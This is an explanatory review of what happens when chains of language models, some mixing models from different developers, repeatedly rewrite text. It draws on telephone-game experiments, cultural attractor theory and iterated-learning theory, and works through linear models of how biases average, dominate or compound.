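# Chains that mix language models from different developers: do their biases cancel or compound?

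## What a chain of language models is, and what an attractor is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. When the output of one model becomes the input of the next, the models form a chain. This happens when someone asks a chatbot to shorten an article that another chatbot drafted. Companies also build chains deliberately by having several AI agents work on a document in turn. Each model changes the text a little, often in a consistent direction, such as making it slightly shorter or friendlier. Over many steps these changes can add up, so that the text drifts toward a state that depends more on the models than on the original text.

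A chain can mix models from different companies. If OpenAI's and Meta's models have opposite biases, a chain that alternates between them might keep a text close to the original. But developers train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods, so their models may share biases, which mixing cannot cancel. Researchers have run few direct tests of mixed chains, mostly on small or old models.

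*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much a text can change along a chain. The starting text was a furious comment about an acquaintance who, the writer says, falsely accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's combat service in Vietnam. The writer calls the acquaintance an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". In three separate chains, each with a different instruction, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, processed the comment 50 times in a row, receiving only the latest version at each step. The chain with the instruction to write a new text inspired by the one received ended in an uplifting paragraph about empathy and genuine connection. The chain with the instruction to continue the text ended in a loving farewell to a dead friend. The chain with the instruction to rephrase the text without changing its meaning stayed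 hostile. After 50 steps, the writer is still breaking off the friendship, in more polite words, and still complains of the acquaintance's arrogance. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the instruction, not just on the model and the starting text.

### Where the idea comes from

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method of serial reproduction in 1932. As *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes it, one person receives a story or a picture and passes it on from memory to a second person, who passes it on to a third, and so on. The method is like the children's game of telephone, except that every step is recorded. Bartlett used materials such as folk tales and descriptions of sporting events, and found that details dropped out along the way. Psychologists now call this design a transmission chain. The term also applies to language models when each model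 receives the previous model's text, transforms it under an instruction and passes it on.

In *Bartlett revisited*, people who recalled the same list of words several times kept remembering about as many of them, but recall fell markedly when the list was passed from person to person. False recall of associated words that had never been on the list held steady in both conditions, so these words made up a growing share of what the chain transmitted. This does not mean that chains destroy everything. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that later psychologists exaggerated Bartlett's position, and that he never claimed remembering is always inaccurate.

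A chain can also reveal a bias too weak to notice in one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews experiments in which adults learned a small artificial language from the output of the previous learner. The first learner saw a language with unpredictable variation. Each learner had only a slight tendency to make the language more regular, but by the end of the chains the unpredictable variation had gone. In similar experiments with mathematical functions, the chains ended with similar functions whatever the first person saw. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, people drifted toward favoured forms such as an upward-sloping straight line.

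The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues built a general account of culture, cultural attraction theory, on this sort of drift. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, trace the theory to an interest in why religions or ways of classifying plants and animals resemble one another across societies. According to the theory, people rebuild what they hear rather than copy it, and they tend to rebuild it in similar ways because their minds are alike in some respects. Stories and beliefs then cluster around certain forms, called attractors.

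In a passage quoted in Buskell (2017), *What are cultural attractors?*, Sperber describes an attractor as a statistical construct, comparable to a mutation rate, and warns against reading it as a force. Identifying an attractor describes a pattern in how things change but does not explain what causes it. Buskell also shows that researchers have used the term for four things that do not always occur together: a tendency of individuals to transform what they receive in patterned ways, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more frequent, and an equilibrium at which variants settle. He illustrates this with an existing model of smoking, in which learners tend to shift what they pick up toward five or twenty-five cigarettes a day but also prefer to learn from people who smoke ten. If the preference is strong enough, the population gathers around ten, even though learners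 do not tend to shift what they pick up toward that number.

The equilibrium sense of "attractor" has become the useful one for language models. In this sense, an attractor is a state, or a small cycle of states, toward which texts with different starting points converge when they are repeatedly transformed. Buskell's example of smokers is still a good reason for caution in applying chain results outside the laboratory, because people on the internet choose which texts to pass on, while a laboratory chain passes on everything. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports a related criticism, that people usually learn from several others rather than from a single predecessor, and defends the simple chain because it isolates one variable at a time.

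### Attractors in the words and attractors in the tone

With language models, researchers can look for convergence in the exact wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two steps earlier, so the wording went back and forth rather than moving steadily further from the original. On a scale where 1 means every version is identical to the one two steps before, Llama3-70B scored 0.60 on English sentences and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86.

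How often a chain repeats itself exactly depends on how the model picks its words. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, with sampling, in which it draws at random from the probable ones. Under greedy decoding, the chains soon settled into a fixed sentence or a short loop. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B swapped "begin" for "start" and back again, indefinitely. Llama-3.1-8B reached a different attractor from the same sentence, alternating between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. Under sampling, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer, in some cases through all 50 steps.

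A text's tone or length can settle even if its wording never repeats, and Perez and colleagues measured this kind of attractor. This looser convergence also occurs outside prose. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a paper on code that language models repeatedly rewrite, cites an experiment in which a picture was turned into a caption, the caption into a new picture, and so on. The 700 runs ended in just 12 visual motifs.

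### The telephone-game experiment

Perez and colleagues released their study in July 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The main experiment used six models from three companies: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral AI. (The paper's introduction refers to five models, but the methods and results cover six.) Each chain in this experiment used a single model for all its steps.

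The 20 starting texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social-media comments, which the researchers picked to vary widely in the properties they wanted to track. Each chain followed one of three instructions, "rephrase", "take inspiration" or "continue", for 50 steps. Because the models sample their words at random, the researchers ran every combination five times with different random seeds, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts. The companion site of *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* lets readers step through them one by one.

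At every step they recorded four properties of the text:

- Toxicity, the probability from 0 to 1 that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, as an automatic classifier estimates it.
- Positivity, a score from −1 to 1 from a tool that adds up the emotional charge of the words.
- Difficulty, an index built from sentence length and the share of long words, which roughly gives the years of schooling a reader needs.
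- Length, in characters.

These measures are crude. A word-counting tool can score a cheerfully worded obituary as good news, and the choice of measure can change the finding. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that emotion stayed stable in ChatGPT's retellings, while an earlier study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT favoured negative information. Both results may well be right, because the earlier study counted which pieces of the original survived, while the later one had people judge the whole retelling, including whatever ChatGPT had added.

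### Position and strength

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues compared where texts began with where they ended. For a given model, instruction and property they had 100 chains, and through these 100 points they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here, I is the intercept and s is the slope. A slope of 0 means that all texts are expected to end at the same value, wherever they started. A slope of 1 means that the differences between the starting texts are just as large at the end of the chain.

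Suppose now that the final text starts a second chain of the same kind, and that the same line applies again. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating this brings the value ever closer to one point, the point that the line maps onto itself. Setting x = I + s·x and solving for x gives

position = I / (1 − s)

and the authors define

strength = 1 − s.

The position is the value at which the property settles. The strength measures how completely the chain has erased the starting value's influence, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

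If I = 0.35 and s = 0.3, the attractor's position is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.7. A text that starts at 0.9 is expected to reach 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62 after one chain and 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.536 after a second. Each chain multiplies the text's expected distance from the attractor by 0.3, so the distance shrinks from 0.4 to 0.12 and then to 0.036. A text that starts below the attractor, at 0.1, is expected to rise to 0.38 and then to 0.464.

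The slope describes a whole chain of 50 steps, not a single rewrite. If every step in the example pulled equally hard, each would remove only about 2.4% of the remaining distance, too little to notice in one rewrite. Strengths from chains of different lengths are therefore not comparable. At that rate, the same model stopped after ten steps would show a strength of about 0.21 instead of 0.7.

Real chains are less orderly than the straight line. Toxicity fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. Mistral-7B, when told to continue a text about making a board game accessible, went from 12 hashtags in one version to 283 in the next (the researchers filtered out such hashtags before the main analysis). A bigger problem for the method is that the positivity of texts from the two Llama models clustered around two separate values. A regression still returns a single position, and few actual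 texts may lie near it. The researchers checked the method by predicting the end state from only the first ten steps. They judged by eye that the predictions agreed with the texts at step 50, so the check supports the general picture more than any exact figure.

### What the single-model chains showed

Freer instructions produced stronger attractors. "Continue" produced the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Under the study's statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the gap in strength between "continue" and "rephrase" was between 0.22 and 0.42. Part of this gap may arise because a model that passes on only its continuation discards the text it received. But Perez and colleagues also varied freedom alone, by telling Llama3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attraction, in every property except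 length.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. It settled close to zero in all six models, and the estimated differences between models were smaller than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope for toxicity presumably depends heavily on the five social-media comments, because scientific abstracts and news reports are seldom abusive. A repetition with 100 starting texts gave similar results, though only for Llama3-8B.

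Llama3-8B settled at a clearly lower positivity than four of the other five models; the gap to GPT-4o-mini lay between 0.20 and 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. For length, the plots show that GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. The formal comparison found no significant differences in the positions for length or difficulty, but it could hardly have found any, because its margins of uncertainty are about as wide as those the paper's stated starting assumptions would produce without any data. This result is therefore not evidence that the models agree on length or difficulty.

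A single rewriting is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a long chain. The texts after one step often differed from those later in the chain, especially under the two freer instructions. For one starting text under "take inspiration", Mistral-7B's first version was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

All six models date from 2024 or before, and developers have since replaced them several times. Three were small or outdated even when the study came out. The measured positions and strengths apply only to those models. The method carries over to newer models, and so, more tentatively, does the lesson that the pull depends on the property and the instruction.

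The results raise the question of why models from three companies agree so closely on toxicity but differ on positivity. Developers train a model in two stages, and either could be responsible. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards, which shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Models could be pulled the same way because they learned from similar text or because their developers rewarded similar behavior. Perez and colleagues compared two of the models with versions from before post-training, which is relevant evidence but does not settle which stage is responsible.

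### Four things that mixing could do

A mixed chain uses different models for different steps, and here the models come from different developers. As an invented example, suppose that model A, used alone, brings the positivity of any text to 0.3, and model B, used alone, brings it to 0.7. Two texts start at −0.6 and 0.0 and go through a long chain in which A and B take turns.

| Outcome | Where the two texts end |
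|---|---|
| Cancel: the drift disappears | Near −0.6 and 0.0, where they began |
| Compromise: the text settles between the models' attractors | Both near 0.5 |
| Dominate: the text settles near one model's attractor | Both near 0.7, or both near 0.3 |
| Compound: the text drifts further than under either model | Both near 0.9 |

Biases cancel in the full sense when texts keep their different starting values, so that the slope stays near 1 and the strength near 0. A compromise between two models can look like cancellation if a text happens to start at the compromise value. Suppose that one model alone brings every text to 400 characters, another brings every text to 1,200, and a text of 800 characters comes out of the mixed chain at 800. If a text of 2,000 characters also comes out at 800, the chain has an attractor as strong as before, and the first text happened to start on it. Only an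 experiment with a wide spread of starting texts can show whether the biases cancel.

Averages can also mislead by hiding a split among the texts. If half of the texts end at 0.3 and half at 0.7, their mean is 0.5, although no text has settled between the two models. The two-peaked results for the Llama models already suggest that one has to look at the individual chains.

To show that biases compound, researchers also need single-model chains of the same length, with the same instruction and starting texts. If they do compound, the mixed chain's attractor should lie outside the range of the single models' attractors, on the side away from the starting texts. A text can also end further from its start because the mixed chain pulls it more strongly toward a point inside that range. This would be a weaker form of compounding, visible in the attractor's strength, while its position would look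 like a compromise between the models.

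## What theory predicts when models with different pulls take turns

The simplest theory of a mixed chain follows one property of a text, such as its positivity, while two models take turns rewriting it. Assume that each rewrite moves the property a fixed fraction of the way toward the attractor of the model doing the rewriting. If that attractor lies at l and the text now stands at x, the next value is

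x' = l + s(x − l)

Here s describes a single rewrite, unlike the slopes of Perez and colleagues. A model with a slope of 0.5 removes half the distance to its attractor with each rewrite, and a model with a slope of 0.8 removes a fifth, so a lower slope means a stronger pull.

### Two models and one property

Let A go first in each round and B second. A turns the value x into (1 − s_A)l_A + s_A·x, and B turns the result into

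(1 − s_B)l_B + s_B[(1 − s_A)l_A + s_A·x]

The chain is at rest when a full round brings the text back to the value it had before, so that this expression equals x. Solving for x gives the resting point just after B's step:

x = [(1 − s_B)l_B + s_B(1 − s_A)l_A] / (1 − s_A·s_B)

Exchanging A and B in the formula gives the resting point just after A's step.

For example, suppose A has an attractor at 0.2 and a slope of 0.5, and B has an attractor at 0.8 and a slope of 0.8. The text ends up alternating between 0.3 after A's rewrites and 0.4 after B's. Both values are closer to A's attractor because A pulls harder. A text that starts at 1.0 is at 0.64 after one round, 0.496 after two and 0.438 after three, while a text that starts at 0 rises to 0.24, 0.336 and 0.374. Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by s_A·s_B, which is 0.4 here.

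Opposite biases therefore do not cancel out to leave texts where they started. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the initial difference between two texts survives under A alone, 1% under the mix and 11% under B alone. Texts keep their starting values only if both slopes are close to 1, which means both models pull weakly. Mixing moves the attractor to a compromise between the two models' attractors, or close to one of them if that model pulls much harder. If B's slope were 0.98 instead of 0.8, the text would settle between 0.21 and 0.22, very close to A's attractor.

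Compounding cannot happen in this linear model if both slopes lie between 0 and 1, because the formula is then a weighted average of the two attractors and the result lies between them. The same holds for nonlinear updates, as long as each language model moves the text toward its own attractor without passing it. A text between the two attractors then stays between them, and a text outside that range moves toward it whichever model has the turn.

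A model that overshoots its attractor breaks the rule. If B had a slope of −0.5, it would turn a text 0.2 below its attractor into one 0.1 above it, and the chain would rest at 0.92 after B's steps, beyond both attractors. A model that overcorrects long or gloomy texts might behave like this. The straight line can also fail if a model has more than one attractor, as the two clusters of positivity under the Llama models suggest. Real mixed chains therefore need not match the formula.

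### Shared and model-specific pulls

With more models in the mix, it matters how much of their bias survives averaging. Place the zero of the scale at a neutral value, say the average positivity of the human texts that enter the chain, and split the attractor of model k into two parts:

l_k = c + d_k

Here c is the shared component, the average attractor in the pool that the models come from. The model-specific component d_k is the rest, and it averages to zero over the pool. If K models with equal slopes take turns, the average value of the text over a full round, once the chain has settled, is simply the average of their attractors:

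c + (d_1 + … + d_K) / K

If the models are drawn independently at random from the pool and their specific components have standard deviation σ, the second term has standard deviation σ/√K, which shrinks as the mix grows, while c stays the same.

If models share a bias of 0.3 and their specific biases have a spread of 0.2, a chain of four models has a bias of 0.3 ± 0.1, and a chain of sixteen has 0.3 ± 0.05. The typical distance from neutral (the root mean square) falls only from 0.36 with one model to 0.32 with four, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.3. In this example, mixing mainly makes the bias more predictable. It can also introduce bias, since a model whose specific component happened to be −0.3 would have no bias alone, but a chain that mixed it with other models probably would.

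The calculation is optimistic in two respects. First, models from different developers are not independent draws if, for instance, one developer trained its model on another's output, and such a pair counts as fewer than two independent models. Second, the calculation describes the average over a round, but a reader sees only the last text, which one model wrote. Averaging works best when each model changes the text only a little. If each of four models removes a tenth of the distance per step, the spread of the last text is about 0.10, as before. If each removes nine tenths, the spread is 0.18, hardly better than with a single model, because the last model overwrites most of what the others did.

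When the slopes differ, the models no longer count equally. If chance decides which model takes each step, with equal odds, the average resting value is

Σ(1 − s_k)l_k / Σ(1 − s_k)

so each attractor counts in proportion to its model's pull. A few models with strong pulls can then outweigh many with weak ones.

### Several properties at once

A text has many properties, and a rewrite can turn a difference in one into a difference in another. This makes compounding possible even without overshooting in any single property. Let p and q be the distances of a text's positivity and length from an attractor that both models share, in arbitrary units, and let the models work as follows:

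| | New positivity | New length | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5p + 2q | 0.5q | [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] |
| Model B | 0.5p | 2p + 0.5q | [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]] |

Model A makes long texts more positive, and model B makes positive texts longer. Apart from these effects, each model halves a text's distance from the attractor in both length and tone at every step. If a text starts one unit too long and neutral in tone, A alone raises its positivity to 2 in the first step. Positivity is still 2 after the second step, then falls to 1.5 and 1, and reaches 0.04 after ten steps. It fades because A adds less positivity as the length returns to normal. B alone also brings every text back to the attractor.

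When A and B alternate, the same text is 4.25 units too long after one round and about 19 units too long after two. The product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so in later rounds the distances grow by about that factor each time. This happens because A turns excess length into excess positivity, and B turns excess positivity back into excess length. The alternating chain therefore diverges, even though each model alone would settle at the same point.

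This proves that a mixed chain can fail to converge even when every single-model chain converges, but it does not show that language models behave this way. The side effects have to be large and feed each other. With the same halving at each step, the mix diverges only if one unit of one property adds more than 0.75 units of the other. Real properties also have limits. A toxicity score cannot exceed 1, and a model can write only so much at once, so a real chain would reach an extreme or start to cycle. One warning sign is that model A's first rewrite moves the text further from the attractor before later ones bring it back. If every rewrite by either model cut the distance to the common attractor by at least some fixed fraction, with distance measured the same way for both models, no order of turns could make the chain diverge.

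A milder kind of compounding needs only one side effect. Suppose that A shortens texts and makes long ones more cheerful (p' = 0.5p + 0.5q, q' = 0.5q, where p is positivity and q is length), while B moves texts toward a neutral tone and a length of 1 (p' = 0.5p, q' = 0.5 + 0.5q). Alone, each model brings positivity to 0. When they alternate, positivity settles at 0.44 after A's steps and 0.22 after B's, because B keeps lengthening the texts and A makes long texts more cheerful. A researcher who compared only the endpoints of the single-model chains could not predict this increase. The same mechanism could move a conversation in a direction that neither model takes alone.

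### Learners who share a prior

A separate body of theory grew out of research on how languages change as each generation learns from the previous one. Researchers call the process iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, treated each learner as someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. Before hearing anything, the learner gives every possible language h a probability P(h), the prior. After hearing some utterances d, the learner updates this to the posterior:

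P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

The learner then picks a language at random according to the posterior and uses it to produce utterances for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a learner with language h converges to P(h), whatever the first learner heard. The heart of the proof is short. If one learner's language already follows the prior, the utterances that this learner produces have overall probabilities P(d), and the next learner ends up with language h with probability

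Σ_d P(h|d)P(d) = P(h)

Therefore, if one learner's language is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. General results on such chains then ensure that the process converges to the prior from any start, provided that it cannot get stuck in some languages forever. Because the prior is a distribution, individual learners' languages keep varying even after the process converges. Passing on more utterances slows convergence but doesn't change the result.

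If learners instead always choose the most probable language, the chain tends to exaggerate the prior. In an example with two languages, Griffiths and Kalish showed that learners with a slight preference for one of them could end up speaking it exactly as often as learners with a strong preference. So a bias that the models share could cause a large common drift even if it looks negligible in each model.

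### Learners with different priors

The proof requires all learners to have the same prior, so it applies only to single-model chains. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *When extremists win*. In their simulations, mixed chains generally did not converge to the average of the learners' priors.

In the first simulation, each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and produces ten more for the next learner. One type of learner has a weak expectation that 67% of sentences follow the rule. The other has a strong expectation that only 9% do. Navarro and colleagues simulated 100,000 chains of 20 learners for each type alone and for an equal mix, with these results:

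| Share of sentences that follow the rule | Alone | In the mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Learners with the weak expectation | 67% | 36% |
| Learners with the strong expectation | 9% | 17.5% |
| Both types together | – | 27% |

The average of the two priors is 38%, so the mix settled well on the side of the more convinced learners.

The formula for models with unequal slopes reproduces these figures. A prior of this kind acts as if the learner had already heard some imaginary sentences, 3 for the weak type and 11 for the strong type. After hearing ten real sentences, a learner's average output share is x' = l + s(x − l), with slope s = 10/13 for the weak type and s = 10/21 for the strong type. The weighted average of the two attractors is 27%, and one more step from there gives 36% for the weak type and 17.5% for the strong type. The "extremists" dominate the mixed chain because their slope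 is lower, and an unusual attractor alone would not be enough. The mixed chain still stays between the two single-type chains.

A small minority can be enough to steer the chain. When 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% were almost certain of the rule, the chain followed the rule nearly 80% of the time, although the average prior for the rule was only about 52%. When learners always chose the most probable hypothesis, almost everyone followed the rule by the 100th learner. The parallel for language models would be a single model with a strong habit among models that mostly copy what they receive.

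Two further simulations show that the outcome can be hard to foresee. In one, jurors vote in turn, and each can see the previous vote. Half of them ignore it and favour the plaintiff with a probability of 40%. The others start at 60% but wrongly treat the previous vote as fresh evidence. A jury made up only of this second group rises to 67%, because its members in effect count the same evidence twice. A chain can therefore exceed its members' prior even when they are all alike. The mixed jury ended at 43%, close to the jurors who ignored the others. In the other simulation, learners sorted eight items into two categories. Mixing three types of learners barely affected how coherent the categories were, so the types still differed in that respect, but it almost erased their differences in how evenly they split the items. Navarro and colleagues write that this was not obvious to them in advance.

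In the last simulation, which varied the conditions, the strongly biased group dominated more when each learner passed on more data. The first simulation's formula explains this. A strong learner's attractor counts 1.2 times as much as a weak learner's when one sentence is passed on and 2.3 times as much when ten are, and the ratio approaches 3.7 as the number grows. Navarro and colleagues also gave every learner an individual bias, in six combinations of conditions. The average belief shifted substantially in only one, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and most of them were on the same side. Where extremists on both sides balanced each other, the average stayed about the same and only the spread shrank. In the terms used for language models, strong pulls shift a mix if they share a direction and largely offset each other otherwise.

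In the human experiment, the researchers asked 196 Americans and 124 Australian students who would be prime minister after the upcoming 2016 Australian election. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired politicians, John Howard and the Briton Gordon Brown. Each participant received a tip from an imaginary friend who knew Australian politics well but had been drinking. About 60% of the Americans followed the tip, whereas 58% of the Australians' answers were Turnbull, whatever the friend recommended.

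The researchers then assembled chains from these answers by computer, using each answer as the tip for the next participant. Turnbull became the most common answer when just 10 to 20% of a chain's participants were Australian. In chains that were 90% Australian, 47% of the Americans' answers were Turnbull, whereas a separate group of Americans, asked directly, had given him a probability of 28%. The Australians dominated the chains but were also better informed, so a dominant group does not always distort the answers.

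The experiment supports the claim about unequal influence better than the claim that a uniform chain reveals a prior. In the all-American chains, 42% of the answers were Brown, although the Americans who were asked directly gave him only 23%. The participants never took part in a live chain, and the results come from resampling 320 answers to a single question.

### Whether language models have priors

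In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the theory to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the model received a fresh question with that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds and took the final answers as GPT-4's prior. They judged that the results resembled human priors, in several tasks by comparing graphs by eye. In a test on separate questions about cause and effect, the elicited prior predicted GPT-4's answers somewhat better than a flat prior did. The correlations were 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect, and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

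Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the outcome of ten coin flips, asked how many heads to expect in 100, and simulated the next ten flips from the answer. The chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if the model believed that coins heavily favor one side. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model without this belief could produce the same pattern. If the model sees six heads in ten and answers 60 in 100, the next simulated sample may contain seven heads or five. Eventually a sample is all heads or all tails, and the chain stays there. A chain that starts from six heads ends at all heads 60% of the time. In such a chain, the extremes come from the procedure, and the outcome still depends on the starting sample.

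Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting point. GPT-4o-mini's chains depended on it, much as this account predicts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from any start, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B settled toward the low end. On the lifespan task, all the models they tested converged regardless of the start. Whether a chain reveals something like a prior depends on the model and the task. In the linear theory, GPT-4o-mini's coin estimates have no weight in a mix because their slope is about 1. A chain that alternated between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore settle at about 50%, but Cui and Yu did not test such a mix. All these models date from 2024.

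The theory fits a chain that rewrites prose less closely than it fits the coin task. In the coin task, a program generates the data for the next step by a known rule, whereas in a telephone game the model produces the next text itself. It is unclear what the hypotheses or the utterances would be in that case. Perez and colleagues say they do not assume that language models have priors in the way people do. Their measure of an attractor does not need that assumption, because it does not describe what the model believes.

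Griffiths and Kalish define a prior by how much evidence the learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, and advise against treating it as a belief held in advance. Their definition fits language models better than the belief reading does. A model's prior toward polite prose is then its tendency to return to politeness unless the incoming text is strong evidence for another style. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, are similarly cautious about models trained on their own output, and call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. They cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that the convergence result carries over if models learn from their prompts in an approximately Bayesian way, and work by Ferdinand and colleagues in which non-Bayesian learners show similar dynamics.

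The theory of mixed populations is incomplete even for idealised text generators. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses populations whose members differ in how much preceding text they take into account and how randomly they choose the next word. The case without randomness has an exact solution, but the general equations are nonlinear, and it is not known whether such a population has one resting state or several.

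## Experiments on tone and wording in mixed chains

Under the simple theory, a chain that mixes two models should settle somewhere between their attractors if neither model overshoots. Perez and colleagues tested such a mix in an appendix to their telephone-game study. They compared four kinds of chain: Mistral-7B alone, Llama3-8B alone, a mix that started with Mistral-7B, and a mix that started with Llama3-8B. They ran each kind under the three instructions from the main experiment and located its attractors for the same four properties.

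This makes twelve comparisons for each starting model. With these two small models, both from 2024 or earlier, the mixed chain's attractor often lay between those of the two single-model chains, but not in every case. The researchers show the results in a bar chart and comment on them in one sentence, where they do not name the properties that broke the pattern. They also did not test whether chance could explain the exceptions.

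### What the order of the models can show

The single-model chains give little reason to expect either Llama3-8B or Mistral-7B to dominate when the two are mixed. The estimated gap in their strength ranged from −0.05 to 0.24, so neither was clearly stronger, and in the linear theory, models of about equal strength settle near the midpoint between their attractors. The study found a clear difference in attractor position only for positivity, where Mistral-7B's was 0.15 to 0.64 higher than Llama3-8B's.

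Any difference between the two mixed chains may come from which model writes last. If the models strictly alternate for 50 steps, as the description suggests, the chain that starts with Mistral-7B ends with Llama3-8B. In the linear theory, the first model affects the end of the chain only by determining which model writes last, so this chain should end closer to Llama3-8B's attractor. The size of the effect depends on how much each rewrite changes the text. If each rewrite moves the text a tenth of the way to the model's attractor, the two mixed chains should end apart by about 5% of the distance between the two attractors. If each moves it nine tenths of the way, the figure rises to about 82%. Perez and colleagues do not comment on the order. Comparing steps 49 and 50 of the same chain would show the last model's effect directly.

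The theory also predicts the mixed chain's strength. Both orders should erase the starting value equally, and the mixed chain's slope should be the geometric mean of the single-model slopes. If one model alone has a strength of 0.9 and the other 0.6, their slopes are 0.1 and 0.4, so the mixed chain should have a slope of 0.2 and a strength of 0.8. The appendix plots the mixed chains' strengths, which would also show whether the biases cancel, but its text covers only their positions.

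### Could chance explain the exceptions?

Chance alone would produce some exceptions. If two models and their mix all have the same attractor, and the three estimates are equally noisy, each estimate is equally likely to be the middle one, so the mixed chain's estimate falls outside the range of the other two in two cases out of three. Real differences between the models make this less likely. But if the single-model attractors lie two standard errors apart (twice the typical error of one estimate) and the mix's attractor lies exactly halfway between them, the mixed chain's estimate still falls outside the range about 45% of the time. At four standard errors, it does so about 16% of the time.

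Exceptions for toxicity would mean little, because all six models in the main experiment settled at almost the same value. For difficulty and length, the study's comparison is too imprecise to show whether the models' attractors differ. An exception for positivity would be more interesting, because the two models' attractors do seem to differ on it.

The way the researchers calculate the position adds noise when the attractor is weak. Their formula is equivalent to

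position = average starting value + (average change / strength)

An error in the estimated strength of an attractor shifts its estimated position more when the attractor is weak. If texts start at an average of 0.1 and rise by 0.1 over the chain, a strength of 0.2 puts the attractor at 0.6, but an error of up to 0.05 in the strength could put it anywhere from 0.5 to 0.77. With a strength of 0.8 and an average rise of 0.4, the attractor is also at 0.6, but an error of 0.05 moves it only to 0.57 or 0.63. Weak attractors were most common under "rephrase", so an exception under that instruction is weaker evidence than one under "continue". When Perez and colleagues predicted attractors from only the first ten steps, one prediction fell outside the range of their plot.

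In the repetition with 100 starting texts, 23 of the 24 original estimates for Llama3-8B lay inside or close to the new margin of error. This supports the estimates of Llama3-8B's own attractors, but it does not show how precise the estimates for the mixed chains are. A small error can put a mixed estimate outside a narrow range.

### Could the models' behaviour be non-linear?

An exception could also be real. The positivity of Llama3-8B's texts clustered around two values, and a mixed chain could affect such a model in a way that the average doesn't show. Suppose, as an invented example, that Llama3-8B alone brings half of all texts to −0.8 and half to 0.9, regardless of where they started. Its estimated attractor is then 0.05, where there are no texts. Suppose also that Mistral-7B alone brings every text to 0.6. In a mixed chain, Mistral-7B may raise the negative texts far enough for Llama3-8B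 to move them toward 0.9, so that all texts end between 0.6 and 0.9.

In the mixed chain, more texts end up near the higher of Llama3-8B's two clusters, but none has gone beyond it. This shift puts the chain's attractor above both single-model estimates, which looks like compounding. The change may still matter to readers who care about tone, since the gloomy texts have disappeared.

Mistral-7B's bursts of hashtags under "continue" are another departure from the straight line. In five chains that began with the same story, the length of the text jumped abruptly and later fell back to about its earlier value. The chain seems to have a usual length that it occasionally departs from. A second model might cut such a burst short or add to it, and single-model chains can't show which.

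### The two-step cycle in wording

Wang and colleagues tested mixed chains on wording, with more models but a narrower task. They measured the difference between two texts by the edit distance d, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score compares each paraphrase with the one two steps earlier:

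τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2)

Here T₁ is the first paraphrase, T₂ the second, and so on, and M is the number of paraphrases, 15 in this study.

On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, meaning that versions two steps apart differed by 0.40 on average. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, a difference of 0.14. Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.71 and 0.83. For comparison, Wang and colleagues give a distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

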